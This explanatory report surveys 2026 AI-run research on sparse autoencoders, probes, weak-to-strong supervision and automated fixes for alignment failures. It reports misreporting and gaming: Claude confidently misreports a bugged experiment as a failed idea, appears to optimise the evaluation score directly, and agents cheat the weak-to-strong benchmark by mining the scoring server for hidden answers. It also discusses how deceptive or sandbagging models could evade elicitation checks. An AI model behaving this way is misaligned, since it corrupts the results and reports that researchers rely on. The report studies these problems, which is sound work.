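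The researchers compared it with other methods of detecting misbehaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The scores are average AUROCs over five tests, with each method answering immediately:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
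| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

The activation oracle again does no better than a reader of the transcript. The observer does better, but when the methods can reason before answering, its score falls to 0.823, roughly level with the transcript reader's.

To check whether the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's internals, the researchers gave the same training to two larger models from other families, which scored only 0.684 and 0.647. These scores suggest that the internals matter, but the two models may simply have been bad at the task, since both also did much worse than the transcript reader in the table, which had no special training. In a cleaner version of this check, Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's data to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own and each other's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better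 than the other model did.

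## Has AI-run research improved sparse autoencoders and probes?

Tools for reading a model's internals added little in many of the audits described so far, and one remedy would be for AI systems to build better tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes suit AI-run research because they are small, quick to train and easy to score automatically. In 2026, such research produced an SAE that does much better on an artificial benchmark, and a probe about as good as the best human-designed ones for the same task. The evidence that the new SAE is better on real language models is still weak.

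### A benchmark with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect measures. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations built from known features. Its standard dataset has 16,384 true features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. To generate an activation, a program picks which features are present (about 34 on average), gives each a strength and adds up their directions. The dataset includes difficulties that researchers expect in real models. Some features are much rarer than others, some tend to appear together, and some can appear only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

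The SAE has only 4,096 features, so it can't learn all the true ones. This is deliberate, because an SAE for a real model is also likely to be too narrow.

The benchmark has two main measures:

- **F1** measures whether the SAE's features fire at the right times. The benchmark matches each SAE feature with the true feature whose direction is closest. Precision (P) is the share of the SAE feature's firings that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the true feature's appearances that it catches. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), averaged over all the SAE's features.
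- **MCC** (mean correlation coefficient) measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. It pairs SAE features with true ones and averages their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The best design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested was the Matryoshka SAE, which has to rebuild the activation from its first few hundred features alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on. This pushes general concepts to the front of the dictionary. The Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Ordinary linear probes, which had the advantage of correct labels, reached an F1 of 0.974.

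### Two days of research sprints

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, March 2026) describes an attempt to raise these scores using Claude Opus 4.6. Chanin wrote a task file, told Claude to follow it, and used a plugin to keep repeating the instruction. In each "research sprint", Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Chanin read the reports and sometimes added or removed ideas in the task file, which Claude reread before each new sprint.

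F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day it reached 0.97, level with the supervised probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin also trained a dictionary of the same width on the true feature strengths, which removed the need to infer which features were present, and its MCC was only about 0.87. Claude had therefore closed about two thirds of the gap to that practical limit.

Five changes made up the final design:

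| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Let many features be active early in training, then gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop most of the nested Matryoshka groups from influencing each other's training | An option in Chanin's code, which he also suggested in the task file |
| Correct the encoder's first guess (LISTA) | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
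| Give slightly more weight to activations that the SAE rebuilds badly | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sort features by how often they fire before forming the Matryoshka groups | Chanin; Claude wrote the code |

Chanin credits the LISTA encoder with a few percentage points and describes the extra weight on badly rebuilt activations as a very minor improvement. Since F1 rose by nine points in total, much of the gain probably came from ideas he had already coded or thought of. Claude did useful work in implementing and testing those ideas, but it didn't come up with them.

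The LISTA encoder is more impressive. Chanin had never heard of LISTA, though he thinks trying it would be obvious to someone who knew both SAEs and the older mathematics of sparse representations. A commenter on his post pointed out that SAE researchers were already discussing such algorithms in 2024 and had used a closely related one. Claude's advantage was that it had read widely enough to make the connection and could test the idea the same night.

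Claude could also have discarded a good idea in the same way. In one sprint, a bug meant the experiment tested nothing, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

### Correcting the first guess

An SAE's encoder normally has one chance to work out which features are present. It computes a score for every feature and keeps the highest:

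s = E(h − b) + c

f = the k largest entries of s, with the rest set to zero

Here h is the activation, E is the encoder's matrix, and b and c are learned offsets. (The version Claude used keeps an average of k features per activation across a batch.) Feature directions overlap, so a strong feature also raises the scores of absent features that point in a similar direction.

LISTA, short for "learned ISTA", comes from a 2010 paper on approximating a slow algorithm that improves its answer over many rounds. Claude's version makes one correction. It rebuilds the activation from the first guess, runs the error through the same encoder matrix, and adds 30% of the result to the original scores:

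s′ = s + 0.3 · E(h − b − W f)

where W is the dictionary. It then keeps the k largest entries of s′.

Suppose k is 2, and an activation contains "dog" at strength 5 and "red" at strength 2. "Wolf" is absent, but its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that of "dog", while "red" is perpendicular to both. Take E to be the transpose of W, so that each score measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction, and set the offsets to zero:

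| | Dog | Wolf | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Score of the error | −1.8 | −3 | 2 |
| Corrected score | 4.46 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The first guess is "dog" and "wolf". Rebuilding the activation from these gives too much "wolf" and no "red", so the correction lowers "wolf" and raises "red". The second guess, "dog" and "red", is right.

There are theoretical reasons to expect this to help. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that an ordinary SAE has the same form as LISTA with a single step, and one step is usually too few for an algorithm designed to work by gradual refinement. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that extra training data doesn't make up for a single-step encoder. In its small artificial test, a method that combined dictionary learning with repeated refinement recovered the true directions almost perfectly once it had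 enough data, but SAEs did not match it.

However, when Chanin and Claude used more than three rounds of correction, or let training choose the size of the correction, the SAE reconstructed activations more accurately but its features matched the true ones less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen something similar with *matching pursuit* SAEs, which pick one feature at a time and subtract it before picking the next. These had the best reconstruction of any design in the benchmark paper, but poor F1 and MCC. When the researchers packed the true features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved but their F1 and MCC fell. With many overlapping directions to choose from, an encoder can find a combination that adds up to the right activation without using the right features.

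A commenter on Chanin's post reported that a group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task two weeks earlier, using the reconstruction error in a different way. After the first guess, their method checks each active feature and removes it if the reconstruction would be about as good without it. In the example above, it would remove "wolf", because "dog" already accounts for everything "wolf" seemed to explain. According to the commenter, the method removes about a third of the active features.

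This figure comes from the commenter, and Claude wrote the full report behind it. If it is right, the agents beat the supervised probes. This is possible because 0.97 was not an upper limit, since each probe applies a single linear rule to the activation and can't take account of which other features are present.

### Does the gain carry over to real models?

Chanin tried to confirm the improvements on real language models with SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, but the results were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder seemed to break with a 30% correction, the setting that had worked best on the artificial data. With smaller corrections, he could not distinguish any effect from noise. He thinks sorting the features by frequency almost certainly helps, but he hasn't proved it.

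Chanin estimates that properly evaluating a single change on SAEBench can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. Scores vary from one training run to the next, so each change needs several runs at several levels of sparsity, and one score often rises while another falls. Claude could try an idea on the artificial benchmark in 20 minutes, but a researcher without a large budget can't check many of its successes on SAEBench.

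Later work on real models gives some reason for doubt. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews experiments with related encoders. Extra rounds of refinement improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well probes worked on the SAE's features. In some set-ups, refinement also split concepts across several features or left more features that never fire. Matching pursuit SAEs for Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern as on the artificial benchmark, with better reconstruction but worse probing results. These experiments show that better reconstruction does not guarantee better probing, but none of them tested Claude's encoder, which makes a single partial correction and is trained with that correction in place.

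*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests themselves. It trains 35 SAEs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, and adds a perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones. A good test should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last. The 35 trained SAEs cover five established designs, but not Claude's.

Even if the gain were confirmed, the SAE might not be more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE features rarely improved on ordinary probes, and a better encoder would address this only if poor detection of features was the cause. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, SAEs fall short of probes even though every concept is a single direction by design, which suggests that poor detection is part of the cause. But real models may also represent some concepts in ways that no list of directions captures, and an SAE tuned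 to artificial data can't fix that.

### Evolving a probe

The evidence for probes is stronger, because researchers tested AI-designed probes on real activations and compared them with human-designed ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that needed little compute to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes look for the user's intent rather than knowledge the model hides, but both tasks use the same tool.

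The researchers' main problem was long prompts. Training on these takes a lot of compute, so they trained their probes on short ones and hoped the probes would still work when someone hid a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The *attention probe*, a standard design, takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt. In a very long prompt, the harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones, and the probe missed 88% of attacks. To solve this, the researchers replaced the average with the score of the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text.

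They also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write variations on a program. An automatic test scores each variation, and the best ones become examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve started from the attention probe and produced about 2,500 designs. The table compares two of them with other methods on held-out data. Test error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

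| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (AlphaEvolve's starting point) | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 7.8% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Best human design by test error | 1.7% | 2.50% |
| Human design chosen for further work | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 2.04% |

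AlphaEvolve's final design beat the attention probe it started from in more than 96% of resamples. It roughly tied with the human design chosen for further work, which came out ahead in 51% of resamples. Retraining the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better than either design, but training cost 22 times as much.

AlphaEvolve also arrived at the researchers' main idea. Its early design takes the highest-scoring token, as theirs does, and then learns how to weight several such scores. The final design also uses the lowest scores, among other additions. Finding the idea through an automatic search is an achievement, but it led to almost no improvement over the human designs.

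The comparison is slightly less clean because the scores that guided AlphaEvolve included some long-prompt data, which the researchers normally kept for the final evaluation. They argue that this didn't distort the results much, because the same designs also performed well on a different model, Gemma-2-9B, and on unrelated tasks such as judging truthfulness and classifying news. On those tasks, however, AlphaEvolve's designs had the same median AUROC (0.975) as the attention probe it started from. This suggests that the designs are good, but that their improvement over the attention probe is specific to long prompts.

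People also had to do a lot of work to support the search. Kramár and colleagues describe building a test environment, doing a small run, finding out why results on other measures lagged, and repeating the process on a larger scale. When they used AlphaEvolve to write better attack prompts, it sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted a missing reply as a successful attack. The researchers changed the scoring to count missing replies as failures.

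### Why the best of many trials looks too good

In AlphaEvolve's search, the best score improved sharply near the start. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to "climbing randomness". A probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers used to initialise it, so a search that keeps the best scores will keep probes that scored well by chance along with better ones. They reduced the problem by training each candidate several times with different random numbers, but the improvement on test data was still smaller than expected from the search scores.

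The effect can be large even when no design is better than any other. Suppose every probe has a true error of 3.5%, and each measurement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the lowest measured error will on average be:

| Designs tried | Best measured error | Error of that design when tested again |
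|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 2,500 | 2.4–2.5% | 3.5% |

After 2,500 trials, the best-scoring design appears to make almost a third fewer errors, even though nothing has improved. Measuring every design nine times and averaging the results would cut the noise to 0.1 points, and the best of the 2,500 would then appear to have an error of about 3.15%. Testing the chosen design once on new data removes the bias completely, as long as nobody picks a different one afterwards.

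Each of AlphaEvolve's 2,500 programs builds on earlier ones, so they are not independent, and these figures don't describe its search exactly. But Kramár and colleagues retrained the designs and tested them on separate data, so the gain from 3.53% to 2.53% can't come from this bias in the search.

Their results show how much it matters which data is used to select a probe. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. For one of the leading designs, the version they kept had a test error of 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for the version ranked in the middle on validation data. The lowest test error among the 100 was 1.9%. A researcher who had used the test data to choose would have reported that figure, which was partly due to luck.

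People who try many ideas also have this problem, but an AI system can try far more in a week. A co-author of the probe paper commented on Chanin's experiment that he suspects many reported gains from automated research are noise. He also said that Claude seemed to be optimising the evaluation score directly. Chanin agreed that his study probably had a lot of this, but he thinks the method is still worthwhile if one idea in ten is truly insightful.

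However, luck is unlikely to explain most of Claude's 0.09 gain in F1. In the benchmark paper, scores for most SAE designs varied too little between training runs for the differences to be visible on the graphs. Noise is a more plausible explanation for the smallest changes, such as the extra weight on badly rebuilt activations.

A bigger worry, which Chanin also raises, is that Claude tuned the SAE to one artificial model. Retraining it with a new random seed would not reveal this, because the new data would have the same number of true features, hierarchy and amount of overlap. He plans to test the changes on a range of artificial models with different properties. This would take much less compute than SAEBench and would catch some of the overfitting, but not failures caused by something all the artificial models leave out.

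### Other AI-run work in 2026

Larger systems now work on SAE design as one of many research tasks. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sakana AI system in which coding agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. People prepared five tasks for it, choosing the starting program and the measure of success for each. One task was to improve SAEs for two real models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Fourteen combinations of language model and coding tool attempted each task, with 20 rounds of ideas per attempt.

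The SAE task was to rebuild activations more accurately at the same level of sparsity, without disturbing the model's behaviour or leaving features unused. Accurate rebuilding is a risky target because matching pursuit SAEs do it well and still fail to find the true features. Lange and colleagues report that the best scores rose over the course of the searches, but the best score so far can never fall, so luck alone would produce some rise. Across all five tasks, attempts with better final results tended to produce papers that an AI reviewer rated more highly. The researchers caution that these ratings do not show the science is correct.

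Other papers credit AI systems with narrower contributions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes an SAE with fewer parameters, states that Claude Code helped implement its software. Kramár and colleagues report a more substantial contribution to a system in which a probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other models suggested the core of an algorithm that efficiently finds the best thresholds for any given budget, and one of the researchers checked and extensively edited it with further help from AI.

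People could check that algorithm by working through the mathematics, and they could check the new probes and SAEs against known answers. AI systems have also designed a truth probe for weak-to-strong training, where the method can't use the correct answers.

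## Can AI researchers devise ways to draw out what a stronger model knows?

Weak-to-strong supervision simulates the hardest part of knowledge elicitation, the lack of correct answers to learn from, but experimenters can still grade the results. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had done far better on this problem than two human researchers. The agents found effective ways to draw out a stronger model's ability, but that model had no incentive to hide it.

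### A teacher that knows less than its student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people will one day have to train models on work they can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. To imitate this, they trained a large model on labels from a small one. The small model stands in for the people, and its labels are often wrong.

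The large model could learn to copy its teacher, mistakes included. But a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task calls for, rather than teach a new one, and labels that are right more often than not may be enough. This makes the set-up an analogue of knowledge elicitation, and Burns and colleagues present it as a general way to study ARC's problem by experiment.

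They measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 means the student reaches 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%. With a gap of 20 points, a one-point error in the student's measured accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

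On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models when it trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But no method worked well in every setting, and results were particularly poor on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

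Later theory supports the basic idea. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns that a student trained too long on weak labels will start to fit the teacher's mistakes.

### Nine agents and two researchers

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two open Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. They are small enough that each training run takes less than two hours. The three tasks, each with two possible answers, were to judge which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. Each task had test data similar to the training data, plus test data that was harder or came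 from a different source.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods:

- training on all the teacher's labels;
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about;
- starting from the strong model's own untrained answers;
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher.

Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. They received working code for the human baselines, functions for training and running models, and a forum where they could share results. Each also got a deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The researchers removed the true labels from the agents' workspaces, but an agent could send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five more days, 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 in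 computing and model fees, the agents' best PGR was 0.97.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods that the agents found:

| Method | PGR on chat | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Find a truth direction without labels, favour examples where it agrees with the teacher, then reward consistent answers |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimate where the teacher tends to be wrong and correct its labels using the strong model's untrained opinion |
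| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's own sense of which examples are alike |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Train on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them at a lower learning rate |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Trust the labels of examples on which the student improves most during training |

The human score was fairly easy to beat. The curriculum method is a small variation on one of the methods the researchers had tuned, yet it scored nearly three times as high as their best. They had evidently missed some easy gains in seven days of tuning. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the two researchers only tuned existing ones.

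The agents' scores are probably somewhat inflated too, for the same reason as in AlphaEvolve's search for probes. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' results on tasks they had not been optimising for are therefore a better guide.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

The method that scored 0.93 starts with *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a way to train a probe for truth without labels for what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS. Collin Burns led both this work and OpenAI's.

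It takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. CCS records the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

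L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

In the original tests, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. However, a probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, which requires labels.

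Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimise the CCS loss. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, many of the probes learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the subtraction step removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

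### What the agents built on it

The agents' method applies CCS to pairs of chat replies and uses the teacher's labels to keep it on course:

1. Show the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and record its activations. Train a CCS probe at every layer and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Read the probe in whichever direction agrees with the teacher on most examples.
3. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the example gets a very small weight.
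4. Draw a training set according to these weights and train the strong model on it once, with the replies in both orders.
5. Refine the model without any labels. Nudge the trained parameters in a random direction and in the opposite direction, score both versions on 200 unlabelled training examples, and move towards the better one. Repeat many times.
6. Do all this from 16 random starting points and average the answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

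The score in step 5 is consistency multiplied by confidence:

consistency = 1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|

confidence = |2p − 1|

p₁ is the probability the model gives to the reply shown first being better, and p₂ is the same probability after the replies swap places. In the second formula, p is one of these probabilities. Suppose the model gives 90% to the reply shown first, then 10% to the reply shown first after the swap. It rates the same reply higher both times, so its consistency is 1, its confidence is 0.8 and its score is 0.8. A model that gives 90% to whichever reply is shown first has a consistency of 0.2 and a score of 0.16. The refinement therefore trains the model not to favour a position.

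But the score doesn't measure whether the preferred reply is good. A model that confidently preferred the longer reply every time would score nearly 1. Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in CCS, which trains a probe rather than the whole model. The method works only if the teacher's labels have already pushed the model in roughly the right direction.

Most of the method's parts predate the agents. CCS dates from 2022, and evolution strategies (the random nudging in step 5) and averaging over many runs are standard techniques. The reward for confidence resembles the extra loss term in OpenAI's 2023 study. The combination seems new. The agents used the teacher's labels to determine which end of the CCS direction means "better", and used CCS to flag labels that were probably wrong. They then tuned the model itself using the principle behind CCS, that a right answer should still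 hold when the question is reworded. A good human researcher might be pleased with this, though it adds no new idea about how models store knowledge.

Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

Wen and colleagues also tested two of the methods outside the chat data, on maths and code, allowing changes only to their settings. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relies heavily on the strong model's untrained answers, which are much less accurate for code than for maths.

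The maths result is good evidence that the best method didn't just fit the chat data by luck, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a larger model, since the teacher and student were the same.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, using data about which replies people find helpful. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Both the announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a test of the agents' best method, but the technical post identifies it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78 on chat. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the methods that scored 0.93 or 0.97 would work at that scale.

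The EM posterior method corrects the teacher's labels by asking the untrained strong model which reply it prefers. It failed on Anthropic's data because the model's preferences were too faint to correct much. The method needed some of the knowledge it was meant to elicit, and the researchers couldn't elicit that knowledge. They had only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have helped.

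### Scores without elicitation

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with elicitation. They exploited accidental patterns in the maths and coding data, ran the code to see whether it worked, kept the luckiest of many training runs, and used the scoring server to recover some of the hidden answers. The authors had not predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

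Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. But they show that a high PGR can be misleading. If an agent gets the answers by running the code, it can produce perfect predictions without using anything the student knows. Testing on data from another source doesn't always catch this, because some patterns in the maths and coding data also held in the test sets that were meant to be different. Wen and colleagues had the agents optimise only the chat task for this reason, and used the other two to check the results.

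### A student with nothing to hide

The Qwen student had only learned to predict text. Before training, it did worse than its ceiling because nobody had taught it the task, not because it was hiding what it could do. An elicitation method for a deceptive model would have to overcome deliberate concealment, which was absent here.

ARC's human simulator is the obvious example. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2023 that future models will probably represent human judgement very clearly, so they could easily copy their supervisors' mistakes. Little in a four-billion-parameter student's training would have taught it how a much smaller Qwen model goes wrong, so its tendency to copy those mistakes is weak. If "what the teacher would say" were a prominent feature of the student, CCS might well pick it up. The feature would agree with the teacher's labels almost every time, which would give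 those examples high weights, and it could be perfectly consistent when the replies swapped places, so every part of the agents' method would reinforce the wrong answer.

In the experiment, researchers could detect the problem from a PGR close to zero. They could not calculate a PGR for the SmartVault, because they would lack the true labels needed to calculate the ceiling.

A model that lies deliberately could pass the same checks. Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping model denies knowing the user's gender however it is asked, and a method that rewards consistency would score those denials much like honest answers. The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game recovered their abilities after training on a single correct demonstration, but a weak teacher can't guarantee that a given demonstration is correct.

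Another difference, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI mention, is that their models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the relevant ability was probably easy to draw out. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out, even from a model that isn't hiding it.

### Training models out of ten bad habits

Anthropic's next study of automated researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), dealt more directly with dishonest behaviour. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For each kind, four agents running on a smaller Claude model surveyed the literature, then five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing methods. Each method could use one graphics processor for about half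 an hour.

Like PGR, the score measures how much of a gap a method closes, but the gap is between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score, rather than the result of training on true labels. It combines results from three to five public benchmarks with a geometric mean, and a method that doesn't improve every benchmark scores zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them from training the model on answers by Claude or any other stronger model. An evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

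The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved behaviour for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Using several benchmarks at once seems to matter a lot. In a side experiment, agents optimised for a single benchmark on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% of the gap on another and widened it by 11.9% on a third. The April agents had optimised for a single dataset, which may partly explain why their methods transferred unevenly.

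### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

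For deception, the agents' advantage over human researchers depends heavily on which methods are compared. The agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while ideas from six researchers averaged 20%. But the 85% averages only the best method from each run, and a run can include more than 150 attempts. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

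The researchers also had to submit their ideas in writing and couldn't test and revise them, as they would in most research. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and a researcher $150, although the agent's figure excludes the cost of graphics processors.

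The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet could see the audit score after every attempt and keep whatever worked best. A supervisor that can't tell good behaviour from bad would have no such score, so this was not weak-to-strong supervision.

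### How much of this concerns honesty?

Of the ten failures, deception is the most closely related to latent knowledge, because its benchmarks test whether a model under pressure says things it knows to be false. Sycophancy comes next, because a sycophantic model abandons a true answer to agree with the user. Concealing uncertainty is about what a model doesn't know, and hallucination is about claims that a source doesn't support. The other six are about conduct: jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking.

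The winning method for deception treats Gemma-2-2B's answer to a neutrally worded question as its belief. It then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt applies pressure, for example by offering a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. The best human idea used the same basic approach. The agent mainly added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the prompt is true. These teach the model to correct false statements and accept true ones, rather than contradict everything.

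This method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. It did less well in Petri's conversations, where a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 and lower is better. The untrained model scored 7.5 and the trained one about 5.7, just over a quarter of the way to a perfect score of 1. The trained model also scored roughly ten points lower on following precise instructions, though the test was too small to rule out chance.

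More importantly for elicitation, the method needs an honest answer to copy. Gemma usually states a fact it knows unless it has a reason not to, so a neutral question is enough to reveal what it believes. If a model hid something even when asked neutrally, the same training would teach it to give the false answer more consistently. Chen and colleagues list eliciting latent knowledge among the hard-to-supervise problems that their benchmarks don't cover.

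## How much human direction and correction does this research still need?

Anthropic's agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea for fixing a misbehaving model. That figure doesn't include the work of the people who chose the failures, assembled the benchmarks and wrote the rules against cheating. Other projects' headline scores also leave out human work, such as the hints Chanin put in his task file and the research directions Wen and colleagues assigned to their agents. These results therefore reflect human work as well as the AI systems' contribution.

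### Counting the human hours

The account below is specific to this report. The net time an AI system saves on a task is

N = T − (D + C + R)

where T is the time a researcher would need by the best method without the system, D is the time spent directing it (including setting it up), C is the time spent checking its output, and R is the time spent redoing what it got wrong. The agent's own running time isn't in the formula, because the researcher can do something else while it runs.

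Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads in a small model keep track of open brackets. She could find out by herself in 16 hours, and an agent returns an answer in one. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Researcher's work when she uses the agent | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing the task and preparing the model | 3 |
| Answering questions and redirecting the agent | 2 |
| Reading the code and rerunning the main result | 6 |
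| Redoing the work (10 hours, needed half the time) | 5 on average |
| Total | 16 |

The agent is 16 times as fast as the researcher but saves her no time, and even an agent that finished in a minute would save her none. Halving the error rate would save 2.5 hours per task, as would spreading the three hours of preparation across six similar tasks. If she skipped the check, she would seem to save 11 hours, but half of her results would be wrong.

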